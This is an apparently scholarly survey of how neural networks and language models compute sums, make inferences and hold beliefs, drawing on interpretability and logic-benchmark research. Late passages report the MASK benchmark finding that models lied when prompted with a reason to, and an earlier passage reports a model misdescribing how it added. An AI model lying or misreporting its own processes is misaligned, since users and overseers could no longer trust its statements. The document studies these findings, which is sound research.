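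Peharz argues that probability is an excellent core language for AI, and notes that it reproduces classical propositional logic when every probability is 0 or 1. But a probability doesn't record everything that Belnap's values do. Suppose two equally reliable clinics disagree about an allergy. Their reports may cancel out, leaving the probability the same as before either clinic reported. Belnap's computer would mark the allergy None before the reports and Both after them. A designer who anticipates this problem can preserve the difference by adding variables for the reports themselves.

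Developers might also try to make a trained network follow a rule by stating it in the network's instructions. Barman and colleagues tested this with a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. The language model Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, got 90 of 100 sums right when the numbers had five digits and 39 of 100 when they had thirty-five. It had carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of the 90 sums of five-digit numbers that it got right.

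Barman and colleagues also gave the same model 214 word problems, such as working out a woman's daily income from selling eggs. They asked it to write a general formula for each problem, then apply the formula to a similar problem with different numbers. It wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. Of those 191, it got 181 right when the new numbers were fairly ordinary, but only 90 when they were much larger. Stronger models may do better, but a developer could also send each formula to a calculator, which would leave errors only in the 23 problems where the model wrote the wrong formula.

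## What do trained networks compute when they calculate and deduce?

Networks trained on sums often add by methods other than carrying digits, the method children learn at school. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have worked out several of these other methods. They test each account by changing a network's activations and checking whether its answers change as the account predicts.

The test is necessary because a network can carry information it never uses. Researchers mostly intervene in two ways. In an ablation, they remove part of the computation, for instance by setting some activations to zero or to their average value. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. Suppose a network is adding 20 and 7, and a researcher believes certain activations represent the first number. If she is right, replacing them with the activations from a run in which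 the first number was 30 should change the answer from 27 to 37.

### Adding on a clock

A meeting that starts at 9 o'clock and lasts five hours ends at 2. Mathematicians write this as 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12 and call it modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113 and then worked out how the networks did it. The researchers trained their main network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer the rest almost perfectly too.

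The network places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

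- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine of 270° are 0 and −1, and those of 150° are about −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5, which is 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5, which is 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, so the answer is again 2.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 numbers on the circle, its neighbours score more than 0.99. To separate them, the network uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Adding 1 moves a point 14/113 of a turn on one circle and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 on the others. If the circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number after it scores about −2.

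Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. A formula containing only the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the computation had been making the network's predictions slightly worse. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons (units that each output a single number) with simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

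Early in training, the network memorised the training pairs. It then gradually developed the rotation method while still answering those pairs correctly, and the memorised answers disappeared last. Someone who looked only at its answers to those pairs would not have noticed the change. But researchers can check all 12,769 sums, so Kripke's sceptic cannot appeal to untried cases.

### One task, several algorithms

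In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm, was only one of the methods the networks learned. Another, called Pizza, also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and both midpoints are on the straight line from 1 to 7. Pairs with a different sum modulo 12 have their midpoints on other lines, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on.

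This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint between 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 9 and 3, though the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 12. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks reduced the problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be much closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

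The midpoints also distinguish the two algorithms. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For a single circle of one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores. The Clock formula, though the wrong account of this network, still accounted for about 75%.

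The algorithm a network learned depended on its design, including how much it could use attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Clock requires multiplying values together, which attention makes possible, while Pizza needs only absolute values, which other layers can easily compute. Many networks seem to have used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in nearly perfect circles, as did 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks work for later study.

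Later researchers have looked for what these networks have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share one algorithm at a more abstract level, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training produces circular representations from random starting weights. Zhong and colleagues could accept a shared abstract algorithm and keep their distinction, because how many algorithms these networks have learned depends partly on how much detail we include in the description.

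### How language models add

Language models also learn to add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. A single neuron in a language model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units called features, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as Texas or a sum ending in 5. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, then tested their account by altering those features in the original model.

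When the model adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at the same time. One is approximate and leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one, the model has to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the last digit changed as expected and the model predicted 1998.

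Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the researchers found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learned to add through a different process.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports something closer to Nanda's clock. It studied three older or smaller models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got between 77% and 98% of sums right when both numbers were below 100. The models represent numbers on a generalised helix, like a coiled spring. Position along the spring corresponds to a number's size, and position around it follows four cycles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 2 distinguishes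 odd from even numbers, and the cycle of 10 gives the last digit.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing its activations for the first number in a sum with values calculated from the helix formula. At best, this raised the right answer's score by about 86% as much as patching in the real activations did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was only about 66%, so the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

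Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models rotate the helices of the two numbers to produce the helix of their sum. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build this new helix, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. But the researchers could not isolate the step where the network applies the trigonometric identities, and they say they do not know exactly how it turns two helices into one.

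Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and also two Llama models, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that these models have no single method for arithmetic and instead rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder on division. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

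They sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The model still got many of the affected ones right because neurons of other types supported the same answers.

These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 is responding to one position on the cycle of 10, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be using information about size. The accounts differ on how the network gets from the two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect a general trigonometric rule, whereas Nikankin and colleagues think that many neurons each cover some of the cases. Heuristics might carry out the step that is missing from the trigonometric account. But Nikankin and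 colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a more general rule that looks unfamiliar in any single neuron, because they defined their types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognise.

### Inference in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for something closer to deduction. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have inferred this from two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas, or it might have learned that "Austin" is likely to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

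They found evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", but the model also used a shortcut that did not pass through Texas. To test the longer path, they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

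The model can also use the result of one calculation in another. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

In another example, the researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model suggested disturbed vision. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active even though the description did not contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested checking for loss of appetite, which would point to a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. The model's answer therefore depended on an intermediate conclusion, although this was not deduction, since the symptoms do not guarantee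 the diagnosis.

In the Dallas example, the model had to recall the premises, and the words "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together. A stricter test would use premises the model could not have learned in training, such as "All wugs are daxes" and "All daxes are green". The text would also describe another invented class as blue. If researchers replaced the model's representation of daxes with its representation of that class, the model should conclude that wugs are blue.

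Even then, the researchers would not know whether the model distinguished valid inferences from invalid ones. Water links roses and flowers in the fallacy, just as birds link herons and eggs in the valid argument. A model's answer might always depend on the linking class, yet the model might accept the fallacy as readily as the valid argument. The researchers would need to trace its computations for both kinds of argument to find what makes it accept one and reject the other.

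### Words and their roles

A network cannot treat valid and invalid arguments differently unless it represents how the parts of a sentence fit together. "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P" contain the same words, but only the first lets us infer Q from P. If a network stored P as 2 and Q as 3 and represented each sentence by adding the two numbers, both sentences would come out as 5, and the network could not distinguish modus ponens from affirming the consequent.

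One solution is to multiply each part by its role before adding. The "if" role could be (1, 0) and the "then" role (0, 1), which gives (2, 3) for "If P, then Q" and (3, 2) for "If Q, then P". The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a general version of this in 1990, called a tensor product representation. In his version, words and roles are both lists of numbers, and the network multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list.

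McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary networks learn to do something very similar, though nobody designs them to. Their method has three stages:

1. Choose the words or symbols in an input and the role that each one plays.
2. Fit an equation of Smolensky's type, with one further adjustment that can stretch, rotate and shift the result, so that it reproduces the network's activations as closely as possible.
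3. Put the equation's output in place of those activations and see whether the rest of the network still gives the same answers.

They applied it to small networks trained on lists and to seven language models. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The largest difference from the model's normal performance was 2.36%, in arithmetic, according to the news site The Insider.

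The researchers also edited the representations. In the representation of "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could change the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as though its input had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Such edits worked in about 90% of cases on average, according to The Insider.

McCoy and colleagues have direct evidence against the possibility that the network has a separate code for every word in every role and their equation merely imitates that list. They fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also points out that a natural language would require far too many separate codes.

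This is good evidence that the models' representations have a structure that logicians and linguists would recognise, but not that the models follow familiar rules of inference. The equation replaces only the network's representation of its input, and the original network still computes the answer from there. A model could represent "If P, then Q" correctly and still always affirm the consequent, inferring P from Q.

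### Contents that a model is ready to express

In another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues investigate which of a model's internal states it can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the mathematical table that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model could express, whether or not it does.

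Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They argue that it resembles the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain, where a small amount of information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing remains automatic. In their commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The company Apolo says in a summary that the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variation in the model's activations.

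That figure does not show that nearly all of a model's reasoning takes place in a form it cannot express, because variation in activations is a poor measure of importance. Removing the word "not" from a contract can reverse what the parties agreed, even though the word is a tiny part of the text. Much of the remaining variation may concern grammar, spelling and other routine parts of predicting text, which the model may be unable to put into words, just as people cannot say how they recognise a face. The lens also detects representations that lead to words, so its results can reveal little about any concepts the model has no words for.

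### How much of the behaviour is explained?

None of the high percentages in these studies measures how much of a language model's behaviour researchers can explain. Nikankin and colleagues found a set of components that accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance in arithmetic. They measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer when they replaced the activations of all the other components with averages. This shows where the calculation takes place, but not which algorithm the components carry out. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with trigonometric formulas and kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real inputs. That supports their account, but other processes could also play a large part.

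Both teams also ran these tests on problems that the models had answered correctly, so their results are more informative about success than failure. Nikankin and colleagues did compare right and wrong answers. On average, they found more relevant heuristics behind the wrong answers, though they had expected fewer. Wrong answers differed instead in that the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

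Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that a model can make an inference in two steps, but it doesn't show how often the model does so.

### Unfamiliar algorithms and unfamiliar reasoning

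Atlas, the imaginary program that reasons about classes by arranging circles, gave ordinary answers until someone mentioned a fourth class. Nanda's network also uses an unusual process, but its answers match those of someone who adds in the ordinary way. It handles only 113 numbers, so there are no larger sums on which its method could fail.

Its method is also less strange than it looks. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is a kind of helix, since the last digit repeats every 10 numbers and the last two digits repeat every 100. An engineer with a slide rule also uses an unusual method, multiplying numbers by adding lengths, but nobody would call her arithmetic alien.

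We can write Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for 36 + 59 as a short argument: the sum is between 88 and 96 and ends in 5, so it is 95. Few people would add this way on paper, but the argument is valid and anyone can check it. If the model's rough estimate were too low but its last digit were still right, we would expect it to answer 85, not 94. We added the exact limits of 88 and 96, because the model's feature responds to sums near 92 without a sharp boundary.

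A bag of heuristics is harder to write as an argument. When the model subtracts 68 from 226, clues such as a number being even, or the result lying between 150 and 180, each support many possible answers, and the model chooses the one with the most support. This is more like weighing clues than deducing a conclusion. People also weigh clues, but rarely to subtract. The model differs from them in how it reaches an answer, but that alone is no reason to think it accepts different standards of arithmetic.

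A different process can also produce different answers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that Quirke and Barez had trained to add five-digit numbers. It failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, in which a carry from the last column sets off another in every column to its left. We would call this a mistake, because the network was supposed to add and nothing suggests that it was following another rule. To find reasoning that is unfamiliar in a stronger sense, researchers would need a system that systematically reached different conclusions and had standards by which they were correct.

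None of these studies has found such a system, but their methods make familiar algorithms easier to find than unfamiliar ones. Researchers label features they can recognise, sort neurons into types they have thought of, and publish the cases they understand. A method no one had thought of would probably be in Zhong's unexplained networks or in the three quarters of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues have no satisfying account. Many of those cases may be ordinary too, since a complicated mixture of familiar methods would also be hard to recognise.

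## Do language models' answers show stable beliefs and inferences?

On Davidson's view, a language model can have beliefs only if its answers are largely coherent. Experimenters have asked language models many questions, often using tests that psychologists wrote for people, and the answers depart from deductive norms in several ways. People make some of these errors but not others, and some of these errors depend heavily on how developers trained the model or on whether it writes out its reasoning before answering.

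### Believable conclusions

Psychologists call it a content effect when people accept the fallacy about roses but reject the same fallacy about humans. They can measure it with four kinds of argument:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds lay eggs, herons are birds, so herons lay eggs. | All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly. |
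| Invalid | All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. | All flowers need water, humans need water, so humans are flowers. |

Someone who judged only by logical form would do equally well in both columns. People do worse where logic and belief conflict, in the top right and bottom left cells.

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier language models (described in Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). The experiments used syllogisms (arguments like those in the table), judgements about what follows from a sentence, and Wason's card task. The models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer.

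*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes two follow-ups. In one, Bertolazzi and colleagues gave models a choice of conclusions, and the models favoured plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. In the other, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) found content effects with various rules of propositional logic, which includes modus ponens, so the problem is not limited to syllogisms. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds arguments made of nonsense words to the usual design. Nobody has prior beliefs about nonsense, so these arguments can show whether believable content helps reasoning, unbelievable content hurts it, or both.

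Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when a competition called SemEval asked entrants to judge syllogisms by their structure alone. The data contained 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four kinds in the table, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one of the entries. The organisers penalised content bias as well as wrong answers. In another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model only translates the sentences into logical notation. A theorem prover then decides whether the argument is valid. The prover is a conventional program with written rules and no information about the subject matter that could mislead it.

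Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the effect inside the network. In Millière and Buckner's summary, language models can form a circuit, a group of components that work together on one task, which judges syllogisms regardless of subject. World knowledge from other parts of the model can then override that judgment. Millière and Buckner think something similar may happen in people, who can apply a rule to any subject but also have associations that help or interfere. If so, this is one of the ways in which language models are most like people.

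Other irrelevant features, such as the order in which a syllogism presents its terms, can affect models' answers. Eisape and colleagues (2024) found this effect in even the largest of the Google PaLM 2 models they tested. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in people.

### Might, must and probably

In 2024, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang tested 29 language models on inferences with "if", "might" and "must". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), who review this work in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, report that every model committed basic fallacies. Even GPT-4, the strongest of them, contradicted itself. It accepted modus tollens with "must" but rejected it with "might", as if it had accepted the first of these arguments and rejected the second:

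- If Mary was at the wedding, Tom must have been there. It's not the case that Tom must have been there. So Mary was not at the wedding.
- If Mary was at the wedding, Tom must have been there. Tom might not have been there. So Mary was not at the wedding.

Philosophers disagree about whether the first argument is valid, but anyone who accepts it has to accept the second, because "Tom might not have been there" implies that it's not the case that he must have been. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses this pattern as its example of modal inference. McGee also rejected some instances of a basic rule, but he could say which ones and why, and his verdicts were consistent with each other.

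Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, including some from 2026, with 14,320 questions, mostly about the word "probably". One question says that if Savir is at the party, then Ashwin is too, and that Savir will probably be there. It then asks whether Ashwin will probably be there, and the right answer is yes. Other questions describe two events that are each probable and ask whether it is probable that both will happen. That doesn't follow, because if two independent events each have a 70% chance, the chance of both is only 49%.

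Ten of the test's thirteen inference patterns are valid, so a model that always answered yes when asked whether a conclusion followed could get about three quarters of those questions right without using the premises. To prevent this, Hasan and colleagues also asked whether each conclusion was false or did not follow. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where the right answer was yes and its accuracy on questions where it was no, so a model that always answers yes scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance, and most tended to give the same answer regardless of the inference.

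The wording of a question could also change a model's accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points, even when the meaning was supposed to be the same. For example, some questions asked whether it was "incorrect" that something followed, and others whether it was "not correct". The way people use negative questions in English may partly explain this gap. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" sounds like an invitation to agree, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that says yes may have understood the question as many people would. The fixed preference for one answer is harder to explain this way, because it also appeared in questions without negation. However, most of the models were ones anyone can download, and the strongest commercial systems may do better.

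These errors look less human than content effects. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, whereas Braun (2025) found that language models leaned towards "no" in English. Hasan and colleagues found that some models were biased towards yes and others towards no. They also cite a 2024 study in which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models psychologists' tests of cognitive bias and found that the models' wrong answers differed from people's. But errors unlike people's aren't enough to show that a model has an alien logic. A logic separates the conclusions that follow from those that don't, and a model that says yes to everything doesn't separate them.

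Experimenters also have to choose a standard of correct reasoning before they can count errors. In classical logic, "If Paris is in Spain, the hospital is on the moon" is true simply because Paris is not in Spain. The standard logic of obligation lets us infer "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie" from "You are obliged to tell the truth". *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) includes both patterns in a test that separates formal validity from what people find acceptable. If a model rejected these patterns, its answers would be errors under formal logic but would match most people's judgments.

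### Following a stated logic

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, has several versions. In all of them, a claim is necessary if it is true in every possible world accessible from ours, but the versions differ on which worlds are accessible. If our own world is always accessible, then "necessarily A" implies A. Without that condition the inference fails, as it should if "necessarily" means "it ought to be that", since people don't always do what they ought to.

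In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) tested whether models follow the logic they are given. They wrote pairs of problems with the same premises and proposed conclusion but different conditions on the possible worlds. They used automated reasoning software to check that the conclusion followed in only one problem of each pair. A model that ignored the conditions and always used the same logic would get one problem in each pair wrong.

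When the models had to answer directly, four of the five did worse than a baseline that used only the conditions and ignored the rest of the problem. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 4.4% when answering directly and 88.1% on the same prompts with its reasoning mode on, which lets it write a chain of thought first. An observer who had seen only its direct answers would have concluded that it could not follow the stated rules.

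When Andrieu and Sileo left out the conditions, the models often agreed with one another, but the familiar logic that fitted best varied from model to model. This is closer to a difference in rules than anything in Hasan's results. The difference is mild, like the one between Ledger and a classical mathematician, and logicians have already described the logics involved exactly.

### The reversal curse

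A language model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may learn to complete it and still be unable to answer who directed "A Journey Through Time". Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who invented Barrington and her film, called this the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the usual summary, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A, can mislead because "B is A" doesn't always follow. For example, herons are birds, but not all birds are herons. The failure concerns relations that have a definite inverse, such as directing a film and being directed by someone.

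The reversal curse has persisted in recent experiments with fairly small models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with a billion weights, trained only on facts stated in one direction, almost never succeeded when tested in the other. With differently constructed training data, it succeeded half the time.

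Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what such fixes change inside a model. They trained models on many facts in both directions, which gave the models plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in only one direction. With ordinary next-word training, Gemma 3 4B, a 2025 Google model, answered almost none of the questions about the missing reverse facts correctly. The researchers then trained the model to restore words hidden in a copy of each sentence, which raised its accuracy to 45% for fictional celebrities and about 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. When they never hid the name that the reverse question asked for, accuracy was zero again, so the model could get from a film to its director only if its training had sometimes required it to predict a director.

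Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. If the model had stored a single fact it could use both ways, the two should have been close together, but they were far apart. Given the step from one fact's activations to another's, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The researchers conclude that the cured model probably stores two separate entries, though they cannot rule out a more complicated connection between them.

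People are much less prone to this fault, since someone who has just learned that Barrington directed the film can normally say who directed it. But the model has not rejected the inference either, as language models can use facts much more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to be recalled from the weights. The problem is in what the model retains. Like Stich's Mrs T with her sentence about McKinley, it can produce the right words but do little else with them, which makes it awkward to say that the model "believes" the fact.

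### One number behind sixteen answers

All these tests look for inconsistencies in a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether the answers are consistent enough for the word "belief" to be useful. In a test similar in approach to Dennett's, they infer a degree of belief from some of a model's answers and check whether it predicts the others.

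In one of their three settings, a model reads a patient's profile, which gives facts such as age, weight and smoking habits, and answers sixteen questions about chronic kidney disease. Three of them ask how likely the disease is, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of ranges. The other thirteen ask for decisions, including these:

- Should the patient be screened, if screening is right whenever the probability of disease is at least 10%?
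- Should the patient be screened, if missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy person?
- Would you recommend a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise?

All three describe an action worth taking when the probability is above 10%, so anyone who cares only about the average result should answer them alike. The second setting is the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify who is secretly a werewolf, and the third is predicting the results of social science experiments. Each setting has 500 cases.

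Smolin and Wilder represent the model's degree of belief in each case by a number z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P that the model says yes is given by

logit(P) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and β must be positive. The numbers α and β belong to the question and stay the same for every patient. If α is 2.08 and β is 3, for example, the model says yes 11% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 89% of the time when z is 0.5. So it roughly follows a rule of screening anyone whose probability of disease is above a third. A larger β would make the cut-off sharper.

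These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formulas connecting it to the answers were complicated enough. Requiring β to be positive means that a stronger belief in the disease can only make screening more likely. Smolin and Wilder also assume that, once we know z, the model's answer to one question doesn't help predict its answer to another. They tried a more flexible formula and a second hidden number, but neither improved the predictions.

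Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, by predicting each model's decisions from its answers to the three likelihood questions, and those answers from its decisions. They measured how often the method put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the method accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and the scores broadly followed a general ranking of the models' abilities. For the best models, predictions remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two settings and applied it to the third.

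The weaker models also followed instructions less closely. Many of them needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to recommend screening, even when the stakes were equivalent. This gap had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose cut-offs Smolin and Wilder plot. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may still have something like a degree of belief, which it converts into answers in different ways depending on the question's framing. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

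The method depends on what Armstrong and Mindermann called normative assumptions. Mathematically, z could equally be the model's degree of belief that the patient is healthy. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by assuming that the probability the model reports is centred on z, a version of Lewis's truthfulness principle. This assumption is reasonable in a medical questionnaire but would be a poor one for a model with a motive to mislead.

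A more serious limitation is that the test examines one claim at a time. A simple risk calculator would pass easily if it worked out one number from a patient's age and weight and compared it with each question's cut-off. The test doesn't check whether a model's degree of belief that Jamie is a werewolf fits with its degree of belief that Jamie or Quinn is, so a model with very strange rules of inference might do well on it. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The test does show that capable models' answers are not just unrelated responses to different wordings, which is the minimum an interpreter needs.

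It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the network or to a single conversation with it. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with the same network can therefore start from the same evidence and lead to different beliefs about the same patient.

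### When inconsistency counts as having no belief

Liars also contradict themselves, and an interpreter who took everything they said at face value would think they were confused. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish lying from confusion. It counts a statement as a lie only if the statement contradicts what the model believes, so it first has to establish the model's beliefs.

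Ren and colleagues ask a language model about a claim three times in a neutral way. If it is a yes-or-no claim, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model reads the replies and records which position each one takes. If the positions conflict, or the tested model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief about the claim, so nothing it says about the claim can count as a lie. Separately, they give the tested model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for a client who wishes the facts were different.

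Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding about capability, but they were no more honest. Prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 27% of cases (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, its reply matched their verdict in 84% of cases. So a model's answers may conflict because of the situation it is in, while its answers to neutral questions remain stable.

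The rule about conflicting answers builds a principle of charity into the measurement. The procedure can find only consistent beliefs or no beliefs, so it has no category for someone like the author in the preface paradox, whose beliefs are inconsistent. That is sensible for detecting lies, because no one can say which of two conflicting beliefs a liar is contradicting, but it means we can't learn from the results whether any model has inconsistent beliefs. Passing the checks also doesn't show much, because a model with the reversal curse could pass them if all five questions ran in the same direction as its training data.

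### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I believe that it is dry," although the sentence could easily be true, since a speaker can be wrong about the weather. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the first half conveyed. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the first half from a worksheet.

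Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used Moore's paradox to test whether language models understand this connection between assertion and belief. They wrote 200 sentences of Moore's type, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked twelve models whether it made sense for a speaker called Robin to say them. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference for most models. But when the models were told that Robin was reading the first half aloud in class, acceptance of the Moore sentences rose by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for ordinary sentences. With reasoning mode on, the increases were 53 and 6 points.

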